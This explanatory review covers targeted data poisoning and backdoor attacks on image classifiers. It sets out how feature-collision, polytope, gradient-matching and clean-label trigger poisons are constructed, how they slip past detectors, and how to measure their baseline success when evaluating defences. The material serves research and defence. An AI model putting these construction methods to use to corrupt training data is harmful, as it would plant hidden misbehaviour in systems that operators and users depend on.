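# Targeted data poisoning: attacks that change chosen future predictions, and how well training-data checks detect them

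## What targeted poisoning is and why accuracy tests miss it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the trained model to get one or a few chosen inputs wrong, such as a photograph, file or email, in a way picked in advance, and to handle everything else normally. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to pass a particular bag as safe, and can alter a small part of the training images. A human checks those images, notices nothing odd and labels them correctly. The operator trains the system, tests it on new images in the usual way and installs it. The system works well on other luggage but wrongly passes the attacker's bag as safe.

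### What a model learns from

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and especially image classifiers, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. Each sample in a classifier's training set pairs an input, such as an image, with a label, the class that somebody has assigned to it ("dog", "truck", "safe"). The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs agree with the labels.

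The loss measures how badly the model's prediction disagrees with the label. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, so a label given 90 per cent has a loss of about 0.1 and a label given 1 per cent has a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over the whole training set. At each step the computer calculates the gradient for a batch of samples, meaning the direction and size of the parameter change that would make the model fit those samples better. (Textbooks define the gradient with the opposite sign and then subtract it.) The computer moves the parameters a little in that direction and repeats the process many thousands of times. Poisoning depends on the fact that the model uses the same parameters for every input, so a sample that shifts them can change the model's answer on a quite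 different input.

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and passes it to the next layer. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same feature vector, and the later layers will then process them in nearly the same way.

### Three kinds of poisoning, and one attack that is not poisoning

A poison is a training sample that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two attacks with different aims on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The "dictionary" attack is indiscriminate, meaning that it aims to raise the model's error in general. The attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary, the filter learns from them as spam, and legitimate mail of every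 sort starts to score badly. The "focused" attack is targeted, meaning that it aims to change the prediction for a chosen email. The attacker knows something about that legitimate email, perhaps a competitor's offer, and fills the attack messages with words likely to occur in it. Huang and colleagues ran 200 focused attacks on an inbox of 5,000 emails, giving the attacker a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target, and found that even a small share of attack messages was highly effective.

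A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a context. In the standard example, a traffic-sign classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a yellow sticker. The attacker put the sticker on some training images and changed their labels, so the model learned to associate the sticker with the wrong label. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, identifies backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. A backdoor attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs to corrupt, whereas a targeted attacker must choose the target early but doesn't need to alter it.

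Evasion attacks don't change the training data, so inspecting that data doesn't protect against them. The attacker takes a model that somebody else has already trained and alters an input until the model errs. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The overview *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives stickers on stop signs as an example of evasion too, which makes it easy to confuse with a backdoor. The attacker must design an evasion sticker to exploit a weakness the model already has, whereas almost any sticker can trigger a backdoor because the attacker has taught the model to respond to it.

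Barreno, Nelson and colleagues introduced the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), thinking of programs that watch network traffic for intruders. They classified attacks by whether the attacker influences training, whether the damage lets intruders through or makes the system unusable, and how specific the attacker's aim is. They treated specificity as a spectrum, with attacks on a single point or small set of points at the targeted end. Some real attacks fall in between. NIST describes one on VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, in which someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family so that the classifier would get that family wrong. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues date targeted poisoning to 2017, when researchers began to attack neural networks this way, but the focused attack on SpamBayes is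 older and fits the 2006 definition.

### The attacker's problem in two lines

The attacker cannot set the model's parameters directly. All the attacker can do is choose some samples and wait for the defender to train on them. This gives one optimisation nested inside another. In the form that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, with the notation slightly simplified:

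    choose P to minimise   ℓ(xₜ, yₚ; ŵ)

    where   ŵ = argmin over w of  (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w),   summed over C ∪ P

The lower line is ordinary training. C is the set of clean samples and P the set of poisons, and the defender trains on both together, C ∪ P, which has N samples in all. The model's parameters are w, and ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w) is its loss on the input xᵢ with the label yᵢ. Σ adds up the losses, and "argmin" picks out the parameters that make their average lowest. Those parameters, ŵ, are the finished model. In the upper line, xₜ is the target and yₚ is the class that the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker looks for the P that makes the finished model's loss on that pair as small as possible. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model outputs yₚ, not if it outputs some other wrong class.

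P has to obey limits, or the problem becomes trivial. As Geiping and colleagues point out, an unconstrained attacker could put the target itself into the training set under the wrong label, and ordinary training would teach the model that label. Researchers therefore cap the poison budget (the number of poisons or their share of the training set), often at 1 per cent or less of the set. They also usually require clean-label poisons, whose labels look correct to a human inspector. To make one from an image, the attacker takes a correctly labelled picture and changes each pixel by a barely visible amount. The clean-label requirement also reflects the many settings in which the attacker can supply files but somebody else labels them.

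The problem is hard to solve directly because P affects the upper line only through ŵ, so the attacker would in principle have to retrain the whole model to find out whether changing one poison helps. Practical attacks take shortcuts, such as giving the poisons nearly the same feature vector as the target (feature collision) or nearly the same gradient as a mislabelled copy of the target (gradient matching).

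The two lines do not require the model's other predictions to stay correct. They usually do anyway, because 99 per cent or more of the training set is clean and the defender's own training keeps the model accurate on similar inputs. Some versions add this requirement explicitly by including the loss on a set of clean samples in the upper line, which penalises poisons that make other predictions worse.

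The indiscriminate attack has the same lower line. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write its upper line as maximising the loss on a whole validation set, a batch of samples kept out of training. That loss is very nearly the quantity the defender measures before release, so a successful indiscriminate attack will, almost by definition, show up in the defender's test. A targeted attacker is concerned with only one term, which the defender's average may not include.

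### What one wrong answer does to measured accuracy

CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Xu and colleagues mostly use a poison budget of 1 per cent, which allows 500 poisoned training images. Suppose the attack makes the model put one test image, the target, in the attacker's class and changes no other prediction. If the model would otherwise have classified the target correctly, this adds one error in 10,000 and lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

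Nobody would notice a change of 0.01 points in accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. With 64 passes through the training set, accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, some fifteen times the effect of the attack. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Averaging over many runs would in principle reduce the noise, but it would take roughly 1,800 trainings on the suspect data, and as many on a clean version, before a gap of 0.01 points was two standard errors from zero. This comparison also requires a clean version of the data, and a defender who had one could train on it instead.

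Comparing predictions image by image is not much better at revealing an attack. Jordan cites earlier findings that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as either of them is wrong, which at this accuracy means about 560 of the 10,000 test images. Even without any poisoning, one test image was classified correctly in 36 per cent of the runs and another in 61 per cent. A changed prediction on an image that clean models always get right would be more suspicious, but only to somebody who had trained several clean models and checked that image.

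The example also makes the attack easier to detect, because the target is in the test set. The bag in the luggage scenario is an input that arrives some time after installation, so if the attack changes no other predictions, it has exactly zero effect on test accuracy. Only the attacker knows which input is the target. "Future predictions" here means the outputs a model gives after training, on inputs the defender has not yet seen when inspecting the data. They need not be forecasts, and a label on a photograph taken tomorrow would count.

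In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a special test set of known intrusions and near variants, on which an unusual number of errors would point to tampering. This can work if the defender's guesses about what an attacker would want include the actual target. Ordinary tests miss backdoors for a different reason. The test images don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them can be excellent even if the model misclassifies every input that does. According to NIST, indiscriminate poisoning is the only kind that monitoring standard performance figures usually catches, and targeted attacks are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

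### Where a defender can act

Defenders can first act against poisoning when the data is collected. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attackers who send corrupted samples directly to whoever is assembling a dataset from those who leave them on the web for an automated collector to pick up. Conventional security helps more against attackers who send samples directly. In their overview, Cinà and colleagues recommend restricting who may change the data, recording who changed what, and collecting at varied times and places so that an attacker cannot easily predict what the dataset will contain.

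A data-level defence inspects, filters or rewrites training data before the final training run, and a detector is the part that flags suspicious samples. A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisons it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. Neither rate means much alone. In the earlier example of 500 poisons among 50,000 images, suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Removing every flagged image would discard 450 poisons and 2,475 clean images, so fewer than one in six of the discarded images would be a poison. The 50 poisons left would make up about 0.1 per cent of the remaining data. Geiping and colleagues altered only 0.1 per cent of ImageNet, a far larger image collection, to misdirect a network trained on it. They designed those poisons to work as a complete set, however, so 50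 survivors of a larger batch may well be weaker. Even if a filter removes 90 per cent of poisons, the defender can find out whether the attack still works only by training on the filtered data.

The defender can also change the training procedure, for instance by limiting how far any small group of samples can move the parameters. This does not require finding the poison. Finally, the defender can examine the finished model, but many methods for doing so try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, which a targeted attack does not have. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues found a shortage of ways to inspect or repair a model that has no trigger, and could cite only two.

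A defence at any stage looks better than it is when tested only against attackers who know nothing about it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. For example, if a detector flags every sample whose score exceeds some threshold, the adaptive attacker adds "stay below the threshold" to the limits on P and solves the nested problem again. The extra limit may or may not weaken the attack, and a defender cannot determine which from a detection rate measured on older attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

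## How attacks on image classifiers are built

Practical attacks replace the nested problem with a simpler objective that the attacker can minimise alone, before the defender trains anything. Which objective works depends mainly on how the defender trains. Many defenders use transfer learning, in which they take a network that somebody else has trained on a large public collection and adapt it to their own images. In the version that needs the least computation, the defender freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers, called the feature extractor, turn each image into a feature vector, and only the last layer, a linear classifier, learns the new task. Other defenders retrain all the layers, or train from scratch, starting from random parameters.

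An attack that works in one of these settings often fails in another, and stopping an attack that would have failed anyway is little evidence that a detector works. The designs below date from 2017 to 2024, so their original success rates are out of date, but researchers still test against them. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector against every clean-label design in the table at the end of this section.

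### Feature collision

In a feature collision, a person takes the poison for one class while its feature vector lies in the middle of another. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from the target xₜ and an ordinary "base" image b from the class that the attacker wants the model to output. The poison p is the solution of

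    p = argmin over x of   ‖f(x) − f(xₜ)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the feature vector that the extractor gives for x, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The term with f is small when the poison's features are close to the target's. The term with b is small when the poison's pixels are close to the base image's, and β sets how much that matters. The attacker begins at b and alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step back towards b in pixels. The result still looks like b, so an honest labeller gives it b's label.

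A toy example shows how this changes a prediction. Suppose an image consists of three numbers, (a, c, n). A person sees a and c clearly, while n is the strength of a faint pattern that clean images don't contain. The extractor turns the image into two features:

    f(a, c, n) = (a + 10n, c)

The factor of 10 is a flaw, but it does no harm as long as every image has n = 0. The training set holds two dogs, with features (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two fish, with features (4, 0) and (4, 2). The classifier separates them with a vertical line at 2 and labels anything with a first feature above 2 as a fish. The target is a fish with features (3, 4), which the classifier labels correctly. The attacker wants it labeled as a dog and picks the base image b = (0, 4, 0).

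With β = 1, the objective is 9 at the base dog, because its features are far from the target's, and also 9 at the target, because its pixels are far from the dog's. The minimum is at about (0.03, 4, 0.29), where the objective is 0.09. This poison is 0.3 away from the base dog in pixel space, a tenth of the distance between the dog and the target. Its features are (2.97, 4), almost the same as the target's.

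The defender labels the poison "dog" and retrains the linear classifier. The vertical line now leaves one dog, the poison, on the fish side, so training tilts the line. One line that fits all five samples is tilted about 27 degrees and classifies an image as a dog if its first feature minus half its second is below 2. For the target, that quantity is 3 − 2 = 1, so the model now classifies the fish as a dog. A line that classified both the poison and the target correctly would have to pass through the gap of 0.03 between them. Nothing in training favors such a line, because the target isn't in the training set.

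Shafahi and colleagues saw much the same thing in a real network. They froze InceptionV3, a public image network, retrained its last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poison, and repeated this for 1,099 targets. Every attack succeeded. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, and test accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. They note that the setting favored the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit any label.

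If the defender retrains the extractor too, the factor of 10 becomes another adjustable parameter. Lowering it to 0 moves the poison's features to (0.03, 4), next to the base dog, and doesn't affect the clean images, which all have n = 0. The vertical line fits all five samples again, and the target stays at (3, 4), on the fish side. The collision relied on a flaw in the extractor, and retraining on the correctly labelled poison corrects that flaw.

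Training could fit the poison by changing the feature extractor or by tilting the decision boundary, and we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which change it will make. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the extractor changed. When there was one poison, a frog image built to have nearly the same features as an airplane image, the boundary in the last layer barely moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features were again close to those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed close to those of the other airplanes.

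They partly got round this by making 50 poisons from 50 different base images and blending a copy of the target into each at 30 per cent opacity, so that some of the resemblance was in the pixels themselves and retraining couldn't easily remove it. The attack succeeded against a small pretrained network in about 60 per cent of trials in which the target was a bird and the attacker's class was "dog". It failed if they left out the blending or the optimisation, or made all the poisons from a single base image. It worked better on unusual targets, succeeding on 70 per cent of the airplanes that the clean network classified with least confidence, against 53 per cent of random ones. Cinà and colleagues write in their overview that feature collision fails once the extractor is updated, which is fair for a single poison but too strong for 50.

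The attacker must know the extractor's parameters, which are often public, but does not need to know the other training data. In the original extractor's feature space, the poison is labelled as one class but lies among samples labelled as another. A detector that compares each sample's label with its neighbours' labels can detect this mismatch if the collision still holds in the extractor it uses.

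### Bullseye polytope

A poison whose features match the target's in one extractor may not match them in another, so an attacker who has to guess the extractor needs some margin for error. The Convex Polytope attack gets this margin by surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space. If the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors, then a linear classifier's score for the target in any class is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. A linear classifier that puts all the poisons in the attacker's class must therefore put the target there too. In the toy example, four poisons with features (2, 3), (2, 5), (4, 3) and (4, 5) average to the target's (3, 4), although each is about 1.4 away from it.

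Convex Polytope lets the optimiser choose the weights, and its objective reaches zero as soon as the target is anywhere inside the shape that the poisons form. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, and in a slightly different extractor it may fall outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed all the weights at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons, which puts the target at the centre:

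    choose p₁, …, pₖ to minimise   Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(xₜ) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(xₜ)‖²

    with every pixel of pⱼ within ε of its base image

The attacker doesn't have the victim's extractor, so the sum runs over several substitute networks f₁, f₂, … that the attacker has trained. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(xₜ)‖² keeps networks that produce large feature values from dominating the sum. No pixel may change by more than ε.

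To test whether centring itself helped, or whether fixing the weights helped for another reason, such as making the problem easier to solve, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally worked better the closer the weights were to equal, especially on network designs that the attacker had not used as substitutes. Equal weights also made the attack much faster, with 4,000 rounds of optimisation for five poisons taking 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope.

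The attacker does not need to know the victim's network design, but having the data used to train the victim's extractor helps a good deal. In the main experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on the same images as the victim's extractor. When they used entirely different images from the same collection, the success rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent, and centring the target hardly improved on Convex Polytope.

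Two extensions make the attack more realistic. If the defender retrains all the layers, the attacker can apply the objective to several layers at once, so that the poisons surround the target in each one. An attacker also rarely knows exactly which photograph a camera will take, so Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's feature vector with the average of the vectors from several views of the same object. With five views of a car and a frozen extractor, the attack succeeded on about half of the angles it had not used, more than 16 percentage points better than with one view, and it needed no extra poisons.

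The attack leaves a group of samples, all with the same label, scattered through another class's part of feature space. A detector that compares each sample's label with the most common label among its neighbours can fail if poisons outnumber genuine samples among those neighbours. Aghakhani and colleagues note that this happens when the training set holds more poisons than genuine samples of the target's class, or when the target belongs to no class in the training set.

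### Gradient matching

Training from scratch removes the basis of both attacks, because at the start there is no useful extractor in which to arrange the poisons. Geiping and colleagues worked instead with the quantity that training uses at every step, in every layer. Write gₜ for the gradient that the target would call for if it were in the training set with the attacker's label yₚ, and g for the gradient of the batch on which the defender actually trains. With gradients pointing towards a better fit, as before, one step of size α does the following:

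    new w = w + α g

    change in ℓ(xₜ, yₚ; w)  ≈  − α ⟨gₜ, g⟩

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up, which gives a positive number whenever the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. If g points even roughly the same way as gₜ, the defender's step lowers the attacker's loss, even if the target is not in the data.

The attacker therefore looks for poisons whose combined gradient points in the direction of gₜ:

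    choose p₁, …, pₖ to minimise   B = 1 − ⟨gₜ, Σⱼ g(pⱼ)⟩ / ( ‖gₜ‖ · ‖Σⱼ g(pⱼ)‖ )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the gradients' directions because their lengths vary widely during training, though they found that matching lengths as well made the attack stronger for small, thin networks. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the target's gradient, so no single poison's gradient needs to resemble it closely.

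The attacker takes one trained network, keeps its parameters fixed, and picks images from the class yₚ. The attacker then adjusts their pixels within the cap ε for 250 steps, repeats this from eight random starts, and keeps the set with the lowest B. Most defenders also crop and flip their training images at random. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of the first version of the attack from 100 per cent to 32.5 per cent. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while designing the poisons, the success rate rose to 91 per cent.

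Geiping and colleagues partly explain why poisons designed for one set of parameters can work on a network that starts from another. They prove that training will drive the gradient of the attacker's loss to zero if the gradients stay aligned by some fixed margin from a certain point on and the training steps are small enough. But the proof assumes alignment at all the parameters that training passes through, and the attacker has arranged it for only one set. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee a low loss.

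The measurements are more persuasive. In a clean network, the average alignment between ordinary batches and gₜ was positive early in training and then turned negative, so normal training pushed the target away from the attacker's class. In the poisoned network, the alignment stayed positive throughout training. One reason the alignment might carry over to other parameters is that an attacker with no limit on pixel changes would turn each poison into the target, whose gradient matches at any parameters, and a limited poison is a partial version of this.

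Geiping and colleagues compared attack objectives by changing only the quantity being minimised and keeping the rest of their procedure the same. On an 18-layer network trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, bullseye polytope in under 4 per cent and feature collision in about 1 per cent. On a six-layer network, with twice the allowance for pixel changes, the same objectives succeeded in 86, 79 and 53 per cent of trials, so depth accounts for much of the difference. Aghakhani and colleagues report an independent benchmark on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, in which bullseye polytope did better than gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, succeeding in 44 per cent of trials compared with 32 per cent. When testing a model trained from scratch, it is therefore worth including both attacks.

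The attacker needs to know the victim's network design and have a trained copy of it, but doesn't need the clean part of the training set. When Geiping and colleagues made poisons using one network and tried them on a quite different one, VGG11, success dropped from 45 to 8 per cent. Using a mixture of network designs to make the poisons raised it to 35 per cent. Their method was also much faster than MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates several training steps for each adjustment. They estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, while theirs took under four hours.

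Unlike the poisons from the other two attacks, those made by gradient matching don't gather around the target in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found them spread out like clean samples of their own class, so filters based on feature distance did little better than guessing.

### The visible patch

A backdoor attacker can alter the input after training, so the simplest design needs no optimisation. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stamped a pattern on some training images, changed their labels to the class the attacker wanted and trained the network. For handwritten digits, the trigger could be one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in clean images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of the stamped test images, and the error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. Their traffic-sign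 classifier, the source of the yellow sticker example, classified more than 90 per cent of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it.

The changed label makes this easy. Everything in the picture except the patch matches "stop sign", so the network can fit the label "speed limit" only by relying on the patch. Each stamped sample therefore trains the network to link the patch more strongly to the attacker's class.

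Gu and colleagues studied a dishonest contractor who trains the network for somebody else. In some of the digit experiments they also adjusted the training settings to make the attack work, so their results don't show what an attacker can do by changing the data alone. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks that change only the data. Stamping and relabelling 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 88 per cent. Doing the same to 50 of the 100,000 images in Tiny ImageNet had almost no effect.

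This attack is obvious to anyone who looks at a poisoned image, which shows a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Gu and colleagues also found groups of units in the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. These units remained after the researchers retrained the last layers on Swedish signs, and the new network classified 75 per cent of clean signs correctly but only 62 per cent of signs with the trigger.

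### Clean-label backdoors

Stamping only images that already belong to the attacker's class avoids wrong labels but makes the attack much weaker. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zeng and colleagues, this change alone cut the patch's success rate from 88 to under 3 per cent. A picture of a bird labelled "bird" already contains everything the network needs to fit that label, so training does little to make the network rely on the patch. Zeng and colleagues raised success above 90 per cent by stamping 70 per cent of the class, but accuracy on clean birds then fell from 94 to about 85 per cent, a drop that a defender would notice by checking accuracy for each class.

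One solution is to make the rest of the image less useful for classification. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) made images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending in features of other classes with an image generator or by making small adversarial changes. The network's loss on these images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, which indicates that it could fit them only by using the trigger.

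Two other attacks, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, adapt feature collision and gradient matching respectively. The attacker makes clean-looking poisons that imitate the features or the gradient of a trigger-stamped image from another class. The trigger never appears in the training set, so searching the images for a repeated pattern will not find it. According to Zeng and colleagues, these two attacks work on only one source class at a time, and all three clean-label attacks need images from classes other than the attacker's own. That requirement is an obstacle for someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a dataset of many people.

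### Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues argued that the earlier attacks were weak because their triggers were arbitrary. A yellow square has nothing to do with birds, so the network has to learn the connection from nothing. Narcissus searches for a trigger that already looks like evidence for the attacker's class:

    δ = argmin over allowed δ of   Σ ℓ(x + δ, yₚ; w′),   summed over the attacker's images of class yₚ

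Here δ is a fixed pattern of small pixel changes that the attacker adds to every image, and w′ are the parameters of a substitute network. Because the images already belong to yₚ, minimising the loss finds the pattern that further raises the network's confidence in the correct class. The pattern moves images towards the inside of the class, in a direction that depends mostly on what members of the class have in common and much less on which other classes the defender includes.

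For this reason, the attacker needs very little information. Zeng and colleagues trained the substitute on public images of a related kind that shared no classes with the victim's data, then briefly on images of the attacker's class. They computed δ, added it to a few images of that class and left the labels unchanged. At test time they made the trigger three times stronger, assuming that people inspect live inputs less carefully than training images. In their 2022 experiments, poisoning 25 images in CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 97 per cent, and three poisoned photographs among 12,454 were enough in a face-recognition dataset. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in both. The substitute didn't need to share the victim's network design. Across nine pairings of three designs, success never fell below 82 per cent.

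The optimised trigger contains a lot of high-frequency detail that natural photographs lack, and a detector built to look for this detail found every poison. An attacker can avoid much of it by allowing only smooth patterns, which Zeng and colleagues did by filtering δ after each step. The smooth trigger succeeded 90 per cent of the time, though they tested it with 400 poisons instead of 25.

*Checkerboard* (2026) requires less of the attacker than earlier work. It derives a trigger from a formula, using standard assumptions about the statistics of natural images, so the attacker needs neither data nor a substitute network. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) addresses the case where defenders add artificially generated images to their training set. It plants the trigger in the internal representation that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses.

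### Wicked Oddities

An attacker can also keep an ordinary trigger and choose more carefully which training images to stamp with it. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Wicked Oddities* that changing labels makes a patch so effective because a relabelled image has little in common with its new class, which makes it hard for the network to fit without the patch. Some correctly labelled images are also hard to fit because they are unusual, so stamping those should give a clean-label attack some of the same advantage.

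To find them, the attacker runs the images of one class through a public pretrained network and gives each image x a score:

    s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(f(x), f(xᵢ))],   summed over the k nearest neighbours xᵢ of x in the class

An image's score is the average distance, measured by angle, between its feature vector and those of its nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 neighbours and stamped the highest-scoring images. The attacker sees only one class and knows nothing about the victim's network. If no suitable pretrained network exists, the attacker can train a substitute on that class and unrelated public images, then stamp the images on which the substitute's loss is highest.

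With triggers on 500 CIFAR-10 images, choosing the images by score instead of at random raised the patch's success rate from 45 to 92 per cent. The rate rose from 61 to 81 per cent for a wave pattern across the whole image, and from 38 to 53 per cent for a faint overlay. The benefit was much smaller on German traffic signs, where the patch's success rate rose only from 6 to 11 per cent. Selection with unrelated images sometimes did worse there than random selection, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Which images count as unusual depends on the scoring network, and one trained on everyday objects may be bad at identifying unusual traffic signs.

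The selection method works with any trigger, so the poisoned images carry whatever trace that trigger leaves. The method also puts the trigger on images that were already the least typical of their class. A defender who discards unusual images will remove some of the poisoned ones, but also rare, genuine examples that the model may need.

### The designs compared

The training settings in the table are those in which the experiments above showed the attack working.

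| Attack | Changes labels? | Alters the input at test time? | What the attacker needs | Victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | No | No | The target image and the parameters of the victim's feature extractor | Transfer learning with a frozen extractor; dozens of poisons if all layers retrain |
| Bullseye polytope | No | No | One or more images of the target, and substitute networks trained on data that overlaps with the extractor's | Transfer learning, with or without a frozen extractor; sometimes from scratch |
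| Gradient matching | No | No | The target image, the victim's network design and a trained copy of it | From scratch |
| Visible patch | Yes | Yes | Control over some labels; no knowledge of the network | From scratch, or by a dishonest contractor |
| Narcissus | No | Yes | Images of the attacker's class and public images of a related kind | From scratch |
| Wicked Oddities | No | Yes | Images of the attacker's class, and a public pretrained network or unrelated public images | From scratch |

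## Measuring how often an attack works before any defence

Any claim for a defence needs a baseline, which is how often the same attack succeeds on the same targets without the defence. If an attack succeeds on 10 per cent of targets after a defender cleans the training set, the cleaning may have reduced the rate from 100 per cent or had no effect. The undefended rate is hard to measure because it varies greatly with the victim's network, the training procedure and the choice of target.

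### The same attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-ran four published attacks on CIFAR-10. They first kept close to each attack's original set-up, but drew the targets at random and ran 100 trials. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the success rates in per cent. A dash means that the condition was already part of the original set-up or they did not test it.

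| Change from the original set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training, with random crops and flips | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| No pixel changes by more than 8 (out of 255) | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim uses a network the attacker did not | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |
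| Target photograph mirrored at test time | 7 | 40 | – | – |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 19 per cent instead of 12 for Convex Polytope with crops and flips.)

Most of these changes only bring the experiment closer to what a real defender would do. A defender is much more likely to choose ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, than the older design on which feature collision had worked so well. The pixel limit matters because feature collision penalised pixel changes but set no hard limit on them. One of its "cat" poisons no longer looked like a cat, so it was not really a clean-label poison. Mirroring the target is a crude substitute for a new photograph of the same object.

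Earlier transfer-learning experiments had retrained the network on images from the same collection used to train its feature extractor. With separate collections, feature collision's success rate fell to 16 per cent, but Convex Polytope's rose to 100 per cent.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested every attack with the same randomly drawn targets and base images, the same pixel limit of 8 and access to the parameters of the same network. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 images. Under these rules, gradient matching succeeded in 26 per cent of trials, averaged over three network designs, and no other attack reached 3 per cent. On ResNet-18, the design the attacker had used, it succeeded in 45 per cent. Geiping and colleagues had measured 90 per cent on ResNet-18, but with a pixel limit of 16 and a fifth as many passes through the training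 data.

### What an average conceals

Even under fixed rules, some targets are far easier to attack than others. In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (first posted September 2025, revised September 2026), Xu and colleagues targeted the first 100 airplane photographs in CIFAR-10's test set. They used gradient matching with a poison budget of 1 per cent to try to make networks misclassify each photograph as each of the nine other classes. They ran each of these 900 attacks on eight networks with different starting parameters.

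The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but 58.67 per cent of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44 per cent succeeded in under 40 per cent of trials, or at most three. Chance alone would not produce such a spread. If every attack had the average chance of success in each trial, about 15 per cent would succeed all eight times and little more than 1 per cent would succeed three times or fewer.

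A detector can look effective just because the tester happened to pick targets that are difficult to attack. Suppose the attack succeeds on those targets 45 per cent of the time after the tester cleans the data. Compared with the published average of 79 per cent, the cleaning looks useful. But if the attack succeeds on the same targets only 47 per cent of the time without cleaning, the detector has lowered the success rate by only two percentage points.

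### Predicting which targets are easy

Xu and colleagues propose three measures of a target's difficulty, all of which a defender can compute without running an attack.

The simplest is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which records how consistently clean networks get the target right while they are still learning:

    EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ [network m, after n passes, puts xₜ in its true class]

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained M = 100 networks for N = 40 passes each, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. They illustrate the measure with three photographs of cars, each of which they attacked 72 times (nine classes, eight trials each):

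| Correct predictions out of 4,000 | EPA | Successful attacks out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,995 | 0.9988 | 16 |
| 2,710 | 0.6775 | 65 |
| 110 | 0.0275 | 71 |

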